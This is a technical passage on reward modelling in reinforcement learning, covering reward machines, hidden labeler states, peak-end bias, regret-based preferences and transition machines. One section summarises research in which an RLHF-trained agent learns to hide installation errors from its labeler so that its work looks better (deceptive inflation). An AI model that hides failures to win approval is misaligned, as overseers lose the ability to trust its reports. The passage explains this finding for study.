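good: R(s₀, a₁) + γR(s₁, a₂) and R(s₀, a₂) + γR(s₁, a₁)

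bad: R(s₀, a₁) + γR(s₁, a₁) and R(s₀, a₂) + γR(s₁, a₂)

The two good returns together contain the same four terms as the two bad ones, so the two pairs have the same sum. No choice of R or γ can therefore make both good returns higher than both bad ones, because that would make their sum higher too.

A per-step model trained on these labels would not learn to distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. If good trajectories are rated 10 and bad ones 0, and all four trajectories are equally frequent, least squares predicts 5 for each. If the labels compare every good trajectory with every bad one, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each trajectory a 50 per cent chance of being preferred in every comparison. In the key example, a per-step model at least gave its highest score to the right kind of episode.

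The contradiction depends on s₁ being the same state whichever action came first. If the bell stayed lit after ringing, the robot would reach the second stop in one of two different states, and a per-step reward could treat them differently. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly notes that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards that are Markov in the original states, and that constructing new states can resolve such a counterexample.

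A more natural task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose states include only the robot's position. The robot may move in any of the four directions but must keep to the one it chooses. No per-step reward makes these four policies better than every other policy. Whether a step to the left is correct depends on the previous step, which the state doesn't include. If the state also included the robot's heading, a per-step reward could favor keeping to it.

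To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, using small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were impossible to express, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble anything people want, so this doesn't measure how common the problem is among real tasks. Some tasks are also impossible to express for an uninteresting reason. If two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, no reward can make one better than the other.

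Linear programming can quickly find rewards that produce a given ranking of trajectories, or show that none exist, because each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The method suits tasks that are stated exactly, but with real labels, a single labeling mistake can make the inequalities contradictory.

Reward machines can express some objectives that Markov rewards cannot. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of an environment where a reward machine can induce a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can.

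#### Limits that have nothing to do with the past

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined three broad classes of task and found that per-step rewards fail on most tasks in each class. Only part of this failure comes from order or history.

Objectives in the first class balance several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single per-step reward can reproduce the required ranking of policies only if that ranking is based on a weighted sum of the separate rewards. For example, it can't reproduce a ranking based on the lowest of each policy's expected reward totals. Under this objective, an agent with 3 points of one kind and 1 of another should choose the second kind if it can collect one more point of either, but the first if the totals are reversed. The past therefore matters unless the state includes the running totals.

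Another objective in the same class ranks policies by the first reward and uses the second only to break ties. The rewards already collected are the same for every continuation from the current state, so the past never changes which continuation is better. Still, no single per-step reward reproduces this objective's ranking of policies, except in degenerate cases.

Their second class is risk aversion. Most people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Suppose satisfaction is the square root of the total. Starting from 0, the certain 5 gives 2.24 and the gamble gives 1.66 on average. Somebody who already has 100 gets 10.25 from the certain 5 and 10.27 on average from the gamble, so she should take the gamble. The right choice depends on earlier winnings, which the current state may not record.

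Skalse and Abate prove that if two per-step rewards, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, rank every sequence of states and actions the same way, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No per-step reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root of another's. The theorem covers all conceivable sequences, including those that are impossible in a given environment. They note that it can fail when only the possible sequences are considered. In a tree-shaped environment, for example, a per-step reward can produce any transformation of the return, because only one path leads to each state and the current state therefore determines the full history.

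The third class consists of instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, some per-step reward ranks policies correctly, since a designer could list the states from which return is possible. But if the instruction really depends on the environment, no single reward works in every environment. This is a problem because the designer doesn't know the environment in advance, and a record of past events would not solve it.

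These results also depend on the standard the reward has to meet. If it only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable per-step reward always exists when that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy and the reward must then order the imperfect ones. They add that most reward-learning algorithms fit a per-step reward and will be misspecified in many situations.

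### An internal state in the labeler's mind

A reward machine specifies what information about past events the reward depends on. When a person does the labelling, that information may be in her memory, along with moods and expectations that no designer wrote down. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models such internal states in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It cites neuroscience research on partly hidden internal states that affect how people perceive and act. In its guiding example, somebody reads a text as a language model produces it and becomes happy, amused or frustrated along the way.

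In the model, the learner observes the environment's state s and its action a, and the next state depends only on these two. The person has an internal state u that the learner never observes. At step h, u is drawn from a distribution w_h that depends on all earlier states, actions and internal states, together with the current state and action. The reward r_h(s, u, a) is also hidden, but at certain steps the learner receives feedback whose average depends on it. In the version with comparisons, two trajectories run side by side and the feedback depends on the difference between their rewards.

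The internal state affects the feedback but never what happens next in the environment. The model can therefore represent reading B, with u recording whether the robot has visited the key zone, and it includes reward machines as a special case. It doesn't require the labeler to endorse how u affects her ratings, so it also covers biases such as the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

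For most of their results, Kausik and colleagues assume that the internal state is a deterministic function of the observed history. The function, which they call a decoder, is unknown but belongs to a known class. The visit to the key zone satisfies this assumption, since the log shows whether it happened. With a deterministic decoder, the complete log determines the expected feedback, so the error floor from unlogged state in the previous section disappears and only the randomness of the feedback itself remains. The assumption fails if the labeler's mood depends on how she slept, or if she reacts to something in the video that the log omits.

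Separating the environment from the labeler also makes learning easier. A learner could treat each complete history as a separate state, but with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps there are about 10³² histories. Kausik and colleagues instead learn the environment's transitions from the current state and action alone, which requires estimates for only 40 state-action pairs. Only the reward depends on history, and how hard it is to learn depends on how complicated the possible decoders and rewards are.

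#### The combination lock

Learning can still be extremely hard. In one example from the paper, an agent tries to open a combination lock with H digits and A options for each digit. The lock clicks at a digit only if every choice so far has been correct, and even then the click may be too faint to hear. The environment has a single visible state, and the internal state is the sequence of digits entered so far.

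Suppose a combination lock has four digits with ten options each. If the lock clicks audibly at each correct digit, an agent can find the first digit, keep it, and move on to the second, so it needs at most 40 trials. If the only feedback comes after the last digit, it may have to try all 10,000 combinations. The paper proves that with feedback only at the end, every algorithm's regret, its total shortfall compared with the best policy, can grow in proportion to √(AᴴT) over T episodes, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps per episode. Labels on parts of an episode can therefore be far more useful than one label on the whole.

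Some algorithms do not benefit from the extra feedback. The paper's two methods that estimate the transitions and rewards separately gain nothing from the lock's step-by-step structure, but a method that links its value estimates from one step to the next can use it.

The lock is an odd example for a model of internal states, because a real lock stores its progress in its mechanism, which would make that progress hidden state of the environment. Here the progress is part of u because it affects only the clicks.

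#### Why the agent needs a memory too

Even with a perfect reward model, an agent can fail if its policy has no memory. Kausik and colleagues prove this with an environment of two states and two actions, which one can picture as a robot watching a lamp. The lamp starts off, and at each later step it is on or off with equal probability, whatever the robot does. The robot should ring a bell at each step until the lamp first comes on, and stay silent from then on. An episode earns 1 if the robot gets every step right and 0 otherwise.

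A robot that remembers whether the lamp has been on always earns 1. Consider a robot that knows only the step number and whether the lamp is on now, in an episode of three steps. It can ring at step 1, and at step 2 it can ring if the lamp is off and stay silent if it is on. At step 3, the lamp is on half the time, and the robot should then stay silent. A quarter of the time, the lamp is off and has never been on, so the robot should ring. In the remaining quarter, the lamp is off but was on at step 2, so the robot should stay silent.

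The robot cannot distinguish the last two cases. If it rings with probability x, it earns on average

1/2 + x/4 + (1 − x)/4 = 3/4

Every choice of x gives the same result, and longer episodes cannot improve it. The published proof doesn't account for policies that react to the lamp, but this calculation gives the same bound for episodes of three or more steps. The robot therefore loses at least 1/4 per episode, so its regret over T episodes is at least T/4. The paper's algorithms choose among policies that can use the history. Their regret in this environment grows only with √T, so their average loss per episode shrinks towards 0.

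## Other reasons a reward model can seem to need history

So far the labeler has seen the full state, watched whole episodes and rated each one exactly as her objective requires. Real labelers often do none of this, and a reward model with memory can then outperform a per-step model even when the log is complete and the objective is Markovian. Conversely, an objective that does depend on the past can look like noise.

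### A labeler who has to guess

Suppose the log records what is in the gripper, but the camera is too far away to show it. As in reading A, the labeler wants the robot to arrive at the treasure with the key. She can see whether the robot visits the key zone, and she knows that 80 per cent of pickups succeed. So she rates every trip from the key zone to the treasure 8, whether or not the robot has the key, and every trip straight to the treasure 0.

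These ratings fail the same-state test from the previous section. A robot whose pickup failed and a robot that never tried arrive in the same full state, but the first gets 8 and the second gets 0. A per-step model can't reproduce these ratings even with the gripper among its inputs, while a recurrent model only has to store the visit. The visit matters to the labeler only as evidence about the key, although the ratings make it look as if she rewards the visit itself, as on reading B. In the earlier case the reward model had to infer something the labeler could see, whereas here the labeler has to infer something that is in the log.

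The mistake affects an agent that knows what its gripper holds. Suppose the labeler treats a second visit to the key zone as another independent attempt, which raises the expected value of the treasure from 8 to 9.6, and deducts a penalty for the detour. An agent trained on her ratings always goes back once if the penalty is 1, even when it already holds the key, and never goes back if the penalty is 2, even when its gripper is empty. Under her actual objective, it should go back only when its gripper is empty.

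Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this kind of labeler in general. She sees a sequence of observations o and forms a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of full states s produced it. The belief need not be accurate. She values the recording at its expected return,

G_obs(o) = sum over state sequences s of B(s | o) × G(s)

and chooses between two recordings by the Bradley-Terry formula. If each state always produces the same observation, standard training with unlimited comparisons recovers G_obs up to a constant. The agent then maximises how good its behaviour looks to her.

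The paper defines two ways for this to go wrong. An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds the true return G, or 0 if it doesn't, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or 0 if it doesn't. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the labeler. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the truly optimal one. The proof uses the fact that the average of G_obs minus the average of G equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. This difference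 is larger for the best-looking policy than for the truly optimal one, so the best-looking policy must have a higher average overestimation error or a lower average underestimation error.

In their first example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, while the labeler reads the terminal output. The drivers are worth 1. Installing CUDA succeeds half the time and is worth 10 if it succeeds and −5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the value of a failure to −6. When the labeler sees no message about CUDA, she thinks it equally likely that the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. If the agent leaves errors visible, its average return is 3.5, and the labeler's estimates average the same. If it suppresses them, its average return falls to 3 but her estimates average 4.5, so the trained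 agent hides its failures.

Overjustification occurs in a second example, where the agent installs Python, worth 1, and then NumPy, a numerical library. NumPy is worth 5 if the installation succeeds, which again happens half the time, and −1 if it fails. A successful installation normally produces no output. The agent can turn on detailed messages, but the labeler dislikes them and deducts, say, 1 when they report a success. If she sees no message, she thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that NumPy was installed. The quiet installation has an average return of 3, but her estimates of it average only 0.75. The trained agent therefore chooses the verbose installation, which has an average return of 2.5 that she estimates correctly.

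A labeler's belief doesn't always make her labels depend on history. In the CUDA example, a per-step reward on the full state reproduces G_obs exactly, because the labeler is equally suspicious of every silence. So a per-step model's good fit doesn't prove that the labeler saw everything she needed to.

### What a known belief settles

Suppose the designer knows the labeler's beliefs and corrects for them. Let x be the value of a trip from the key zone to the treasure with the key, and y its value without. Her rating of 8 implies only that

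0.8x + 0.2y = 8

This equation holds if x is 10 and y is 0, which is reading A. It also holds if both are 8, which means she pays only for the visit, or if x is 0 and y is 40.

Lang and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that G is a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose also that the robot can earn a reward only when it reaches the treasure. Reaching it with an empty gripper then earns the same reward whether or not the robot visited the key zone first. The labeler gives 0 to a robot that goes straight to the treasure, so y is 0 and x must be 10.

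In their theorem, the return functions that remain possible differ from the true one by a constant and by an element of what they call the ambiguity,

ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B contains every function of the state sequence that averages to 0 under each of the labeler's beliefs, and im Γ contains every function that is a sum of per-step rewards. Assuming per-step rewards therefore limits the ambiguity. It removes all of it in the NumPy example, but some remains in the CUDA example. A successful CUDA installation produces the same output with and without error suppression, so the labels determine only an average of the two values. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for success with errors suppressed can therefore fit the labels. Some ambiguity also returns in the key example if the pickup itself can earn a reward. A labeler who also adds 1 for a successful pickup and subtracts 4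 for a failed one gives the same ratings as before, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.

Without the assumption of per-step rewards, all of ker B remains possible. If at least two state sequences produce the same recording, there are more unknown returns than distinct recordings, so some ambiguity is certain. But making the assumption presupposes an answer to the question the designer is investigating. A labeler who assigns 8 to the visit gives the same ratings as one who assigns 10 to the key. A designer who assumes per-step rewards will fit the first labeler's ratings perfectly and wrongly conclude that she wants the key.

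Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four settings of their two examples, using exact choice probabilities from a simulated labeler. Standard training found the truly optimal policy in none of them, and training that accounted for the labeler's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred returns. Learning a real person's beliefs is a harder problem, since nobody forms a probability distribution over complete sequences of states.

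*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these distributions with beliefs about features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The labeler's rating sums the same values, but weights each by how strongly she believes the feature to be present. Per-step rewards are a special case in which the features are individual transitions, but a feature can also describe the order of events.

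For the treasure, let k be the value of arriving with the key, n the value of arriving without it, and v any extra value of having visited the key zone first. The labeler's ratings of three kinds of episode give three equations:

straight to the treasure: n = 0

one visit first: 0.8k + 0.2n + v = 8

two visits first: 0.96k + 0.04n + v = 9.6

The only solution is k = 10 and v = 0. A labeler who gave 8 points for the visit alone would rate the last two episodes 8 each, which gives k = 0 and v = 8. So ratings of episodes with two visits can replace the assumption of per-step rewards, provided the designer is right about the labeler's beliefs. Showing her the gripper in some recordings would be a more direct test.

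In general, Lang and Forré find that the remaining ambiguity is Λ(ker E ∩ V). Here V is the set of feature values that the designer considers possible, E converts feature values into the ratings they would produce, and Λ converts feature values into the returns of actual trajectories. In one of their examples, a labeler can see all four blocks of code she reviews, but she overlooks a security flaw in one and notices none in the others. Her ratings are compatible with a return function that rewards security flaws. Adding a fifth block with a flaw that she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still overlooks the first flaw.

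Designers rarely know which features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a model is enough if it covers the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model can. If such a model has no ambiguity, the ratings determine the correct returns. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so a designer who adds features for the order of events as a precaution may need more varied recordings. They propose building covering models from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models, but don't test this.

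### Ratings of a remembered episode

A labeler who sees everything can still judge an episode by something other than the sum of its moments. She may follow the peak-end rule, described earlier, and give most weight to the worst moment and the last. She may also show duration neglect, where the length of an experience has little effect on her judgement.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether these habits could lead people to choose more pain. In one trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed it to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. The researchers balanced the order of the trials and the hand used in each across the students. The students expected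 a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Anyone trying to minimise pain would have chosen the short one. The students had reported their discomfort continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, where it then fell by an average of 2.65 as the water warmed. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the continuous reports, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

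The sample is small, but other studies found the same pattern. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) used pleasant and unpleasant film clips. According to Kahneman and colleagues, each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other, and length did not independently predict how viewers rated the whole. Studies of observers are closer to reward modelling, because labelers usually judge behaviour they watch. In one, people read series of discomfort ratings supposedly from someone else. The peak and the end together explained 94 per cent of the variance in their overall judgements, and duration added only 3 per cent. Doctors and nurses who judged patients' discomfort during colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes also gave weight to the worst and final moments, and their judgements were unrelated to duration.

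A labeler might score discomfort by averaging the peak and the end. Adding a 4 to the series 2-5-8 then lowers the score from 8 to 6, even though the sum rises from 15 to 19. But if the series is just 2, adding a 4 raises the score from 2 to 4. A per-step model can't reproduce both effects, because it gives the 4 the same value in each series. A recurrent model can reproduce the scores by storing the worst moment so far, so one might conclude that the labeler's objective is non-Markovian. An agent trained on these scores would learn to follow severe discomfort with a period of milder discomfort instead of stopping.

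Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. Nothing the students said suggested that the extra pain had any advantage, and the researchers doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. Most students rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, which was false. Most correctly remembered which trial had lasted longer, but their choices hardly depended on it. On this view, the labeler's objective is the sum of the moments, and the rating is an inaccurate measure of it.

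The other view is that a person may legitimately care about how an experience ends or how she will remember it. Kahneman and colleagues take this view seriously in medicine. A patient asked in advance would probably refuse extra pain whose only benefit was a better memory. Yet patients who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally prefer to repeat the longer one, and people usually consider experience better information than a description. They leave open which preference should be authoritative. A bad memory can also have consequences, such as making a patient less willing to follow treatment.

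The evidence from the cold-water experiment favors the first view, because the students were wrong about facts, not just unusual in their tastes. That argument doesn't apply to a labeler who knows how each moment of the episode went and still values a good ending. Ratings alone can't distinguish this labeler from one who is mistaken about the episode, and a recurrent model would fit both equally well.

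### Where a clip starts and where it leads

Imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall and a crash is imminent, but the clip ends before anything happens. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The second clip has the lower sum of rewards, because only the scrape costs anything, yet most people would probably prefer it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to argue that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

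regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the return that optimal behaviour would earn from a state onwards. The labeler prefers the clip with less regret, with a probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the difference.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it moving from 3 steps away to 2 and then 1, and the other from 1 to 2 and then 3. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4, so the labeler prefers the first with probability 0.98.

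Both clips contain the same three squares, so a reward model that scores one square at a time must give them the same total. A recurrent model can score them differently because it can retain information about where each clip began. The labeler's objective is a penalty for each step and doesn't depend on the order in which the robot visits the squares, though the recurrent model's better fit might suggest that it does. Even fitting her labels doesn't require memory. They reflect regret, which is a sum of per-step terms, each measuring how much worse a move is than the best move available. A per-step model can therefore fit them if its input includes the robot's move as well as its square.

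The fitted model then predicts how good each move is rather than its reward. In a deterministic environment, regret and return rank complete episodes identically if they begin in the same state, so an agent trained on the fitted values can still learn to reach the goal. But if the goal moves, the same move may change from the best to the worst, and the fitted values will be wrong even though the reward for each step is still −1.

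Knox and colleagues tested their account on people directing a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the reward and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed it by 1 or 2 per step. The researchers explained these amounts as money and let the subjects practise, so they knew the subjects were supposed to apply a Markovian objective, and which one. After removing people who had not understood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. On held-out preferences, the regret model had an average cross-entropy of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed rewards, people's choices still correlated with how much the van's position had improved or worsened.

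The regret model's advantage in prediction is moderate, and it comes from trained subjects on one task. With small sets of preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the other model, while with large sets both always did. The regret model also assumes that labelers can recognise optimal behaviour. The grid task was designed to make this hard, and it may be even harder in other settings.

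When outcomes depend on chance, the general form of regret measures the quality of the agent's decision, not its luck. A labeler who judged the earlier choice between the chest and the coin this way would prefer opening the chest 73 per cent of the time, whatever was inside, and the reversed ranking would disappear. The experiment could not test this because the outcomes of the van's moves did not depend on chance. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the labeling interface influence which they judge.

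### Clips that start too late

Cutting an episode into clips can also hide a real dependence on history. Suppose the labeler follows reading B and watches whole episodes, but the reward model receives only a clip that ends when the robot reaches the treasure. In half the episodes, the robot visits the key zone first, at a time equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 50 steps before it reaches the treasure. The labeler gives those episodes 10 and the others 0.

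If the clip contains only the last step, it never includes the visit, so the best prediction is always 5, with a mean squared error of 25. If clips also include the 25 steps before the treasure, they capture half of the visits, and a recurrent model can predict 10 for the clips that include one. A third of the remaining clips come from robots that visited earlier, so the best prediction for those clips is 3.3, and the mean squared error over all clips is 16.7. The error falls to 0 only when clips include all 50 earlier steps.

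A designer who compares the two kinds of model on very short clips will find that memory makes no difference. The labeler will give the same rating if she watches the same episode again, but her labels will probably seem noisy to the designer. Adding sensors to look for hidden state won't help, because the visit has left no trace in the full state. If the labeler instead follows reading A and the log includes the gripper, cutting episodes into short clips does no harm, since the state at the start of each clip already shows whether the robot has the key.

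If the labeler also sees only the clip, even the unexplained variance can disappear. She knows that half the robots visited the key zone, so she may give every arrival in the shortest clips a 5. A per-step model then fits her labels perfectly, and an agent trained on its rewards has no reason to visit the key zone.

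## Are the two cases mathematically the same?

A designer who has ruled out mistaken labelers and badly cut clips is left with readings A and B. Early and colleagues argue in an appendix that the choice between them makes no difference, because the mathematical problem is the same whether the hidden quantity is in the labeler's mind or in a part of the environment that only she can see. They call the choice "a matter of taste" and add that, to the agent, the labeler is part of a larger environment even if she never intervenes in it.

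The test task Timer makes this view attractive. The robot loses 1 point for each step it spends in the treasure zone during the first 50 steps of an episode, and gains 1 point for each step there afterward. The log records only the robot's position. Perhaps the treasure sits on a hot plate that somebody switches off after step 50. Or perhaps nothing in the room changes, and the labeler wants the robot to stay out of the zone until then. Any given log would get the same rating under either explanation, so a reward model that counts steps fits both.

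The general formula in the paper has a place for a hidden quantity h and leaves open what h is:

G = sum over steps t of R(oₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here h starts every episode at a fixed value, and the rule δ updates it from the logged observation and action. The variable h could be the contents of a gripper or a labeler's memory of where the robot has been.

### Two conversions

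Reading B turns into a per-step objective if the designer adds the reward machine's node to the environment's state. The machine for reading B has the nodes "not visited" and "visited". Let u be the current node, and pair it with the environment state s. With δ_u for the machine's transition rule and L for the function that names the event in a state, the pair moves with probability

P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

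The reward for a move depends only on u and the event in s′. Every original episode corresponds to exactly one episode of pairs, because the machine starts in a fixed node and has only one possible move for each event. Corresponding episodes earn the same reward at every step, and they have the same probability under any policy because the new transition probabilities are copies of the old ones. The labeler's objective is now a sum of per-step rewards on the pairs.

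*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) proves this for expanded states in general, building on work by Bacchus and his co-authors. Its smallest example has two states and gives a reward only the first time the process reaches one of them. The expanded version has four states, one of which gives a reward. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) proves a similar result for rules written in a temporal logic, with one automaton for each rule. The expanded state combines all the automata, so ten rules with two-node automata can multiply the number of states by up to 1,024.

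The opposite conversion starts from reading A, with a gripper that never fails. Let k be 1 if the gripper holds the key and 0 otherwise. In the simulator that Early and colleagues built, k starts at 0 and follows the rule

kₜ₊₁ = 1 if the robot is in the key zone at step t, and kₜ otherwise

The rule uses only the logged position and the previous value of k. We can therefore build a machine that has a node for each value of k, follows the same rule, and gives a reward of 10 for reaching the treasure while in node 1. The machine's node equals k at the start, and both update by the same rule from the same positions, so they stay equal throughout the episode and produce the same rewards.

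This is the machine for reading B with its nodes renamed. Both readings define the same function from logs to ratings, so any loss computed from logs and labels has the same value under both, for any network weights and any number of episodes.

Early and colleagues' toy datasets show the same conversion. In two of them, each step has a number that counts towards the total only if a switch is on. One dataset records the switch's position at each step, while the other records only presses of a button that flips the switch. The per-step model succeeded on the first dataset and failed on the second.

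The argument for equivalence has four premises. The logged history must determine the hidden quantity. The quantity must be a spectator variable, meaning that events can change it but it never affects the rest of the environment. The environment and the way people collect the data must stay the same. The reward model must be used only to predict labels.

The definition of equivalence that Thiébaux and colleagues use already includes both conditions on the hidden quantity. It requires each expanded state to have exactly one expanded successor for each original state that can come next, which excludes hidden randomness. It also requires the probability of reaching that successor to equal the original probability, so the hidden quantity cannot change the transition probabilities.

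### When the log doesn't fix the hidden quantity

If the gripper closes on the key in only 80 per cent of visits, the log no longer determines k, so no reward machine that reads only the log can reproduce every rating.

Such a machine can still track beliefs. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the cookie domain. Three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in either the green or the blue room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cookie and can then press the button again. If it presses the button before reaching the cookie, the old cookie disappears and a new one appears at random.

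The cookie can be absent, in the green room, or in the blue room, but the machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues recommend has four nodes. The extra node is for when the agent knows that one of the two rooms has a cookie but not which one. If the agent then enters the green room and finds no cookie, the machine moves to the node for "blue".

They call a machine perfect if its node, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and the reward as well as the complete history does. They prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, since the machine can then have one node per belief. The unreliable gripper doesn't satisfy this condition if episodes can be any length, because successive visits raise the belief in holding the key to 0.8, 0.96, 0.992 and so on, and each value implies a different expected reward. A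 small machine is still enough in practice. One that stops counting after three visits predicts 9.92 from then on, which is always within 0.08 of the correct expectation.

The log can determine the rating without determining the hidden fact behind it. Suppose a labeler gives 1 point for each cookie, the cookie is equally likely to be in either room, and the log records rooms and button presses but no cookies. If the robot presses the button and tries only the green room, the best prediction of the rating is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. If it tries both rooms, the rating is certain to be 1, even though the log doesn't show which room had the cookie.

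Kausik and colleagues prove that when the labeler's internal state is random, it can be replaced with its probability distribution given the logged history without changing the expected total reward of any policy that acts on that history. The proof averages over the internal state first and then over the logs. This works because the internal state never affects the environment and the policy can't see it.

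A machine that gives a reward of 8 for reaching the treasure after one visit therefore ranks such policies the same way the true objective does, as long as the key is a spectator. This result concerns average reward, so it does not rule out the reversed rankings that comparisons can produce, as in the example of the chest and the coin.

Moods raise the same difficulty as unreliable grippers. Early and colleagues propose using their method for a personal assistant robot whose owner's mood varies from day to day. But in their formula, h has the same value at the start of every episode, so it can't represent a mood the owner is already in when the episode starts.

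### A key that also opens a door

Early and colleagues state the spectator condition themselves. They restrict their formula to hidden quantities that depend on past events but cannot affect later environment states, and say that this distinguishes the formula from the wider class of POMDPs. They describe the hidden part as a second system that "spectates" on events without intervening. The key in their simulator meets the condition because its only effect is to make the treasure give a reward.

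Suppose the treasure is behind a door that opens only for a robot with the key, and the gripper is reliable again. The labels become easier to predict, because every robot that reaches the treasure has the key. A per-step model that assigns a reward of 10 to reaching the treasure fits all the ratings, so a designer who used that fit to decide whether memory was needed would conclude that it wasn't.

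The agent still needs to know whether it has the key. Suppose half of the recorded attempts at the door came from robots that had it. A model of the environment based only on the logged position predicts that the door opens half the time. If fetching the key subtracts 1 point, a planner using this model assigns a value of 5 to going straight to the door and 4 to fetching the key first. It therefore sends a robot without the key straight to the locked door, where the robot earns 0 instead of the 9 it would have earned by fetching the key.

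A key that opens a door sometimes makes the hidden state easier to recover. With the gripper that fails in 20 per cent of visits, a robot that gets through the door must have the key. Having the key now affects what the log records, so we can infer from the log what was previously uncertain, and the best prediction of the rating is 10 instead of 8.

#### Reward dependencies and transition dependencies

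*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes two ways the past can matter to an agent. In a reward dependency, the reward for an observation and action depends on earlier events, and in a transition dependency, the next observation depends on them.

The main example has both hidden state and a non-Markovian objective. An agent moves between a corridor, an orange room with a key, a locked cyan room with a toilet, and a lime-green room with a sofa. It earns a reward of 1 if it sits on the sofa after reaching the toilet. If it sits down before reaching the toilet, the episode ends with no reward. The agent observes only the area it is in, so the full state consists of the area and two hidden bits, one for having the key and one for having reached the toilet.

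The toilet bit affects only the reward, while the key bit affects how the agent moves. When the agent moves up from the corridor, it enters the cyan room if it has the key and otherwise stays where it is.

The smallest reward machine that predicts every reward correctly has two nodes, "toilet not reached" and "toilet reached". It has no node for the key because the reward depends on whether the agent reached the toilet, which the log records, and not on how it got through the door. But an agent in the corridor that hasn't yet reached the toilet should move up if it has the key and go to the orange room if it doesn't. If it relies on this machine for its memory, it can't tell which to do, because the area and the machine's node are the same in both situations.

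Adding nodes to the reward machine would solve this, but the designer could then no longer just look for the smallest machine that explains the rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead search for a machine that leaves as few possibilities as it can for the next event. Wu and colleagues consider this optimization too demanding and use a separate transition machine. Like the reward machine, it moves between nodes as events occur, but it outputs the next observation instead of a reward. In the example, it needs to track only the key. The area and the current nodes of both machines together form a Markovian state.

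Their algorithm learns each machine from recorded episodes. It first builds a tree with a separate node for every sequence of events in the data. It then merges pairs of nodes, unless the same observation and action produced different outputs at the two nodes in the data, or the merge would force another merge with such a conflict. If the data cover every node and transition of the true machine and contain a conflict for every pair of nodes that should stay separate, the algorithm provably returns the smallest correct machine.

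The order of learning matters because history dependence in the transitions can look like history dependence in the reward. In a variant of the example, the agent earns a reward for entering the cyan room, and its history matters only because the door is locked. But moving up from the corridor earns the reward only if the agent has the key, so the reward seems to depend on the past. Wu and colleagues therefore learn the transition machine first and attach its node to each observation before they learn the reward machine. Each observation then shows whether the agent has the key, and the apparent reward dependency disappears.

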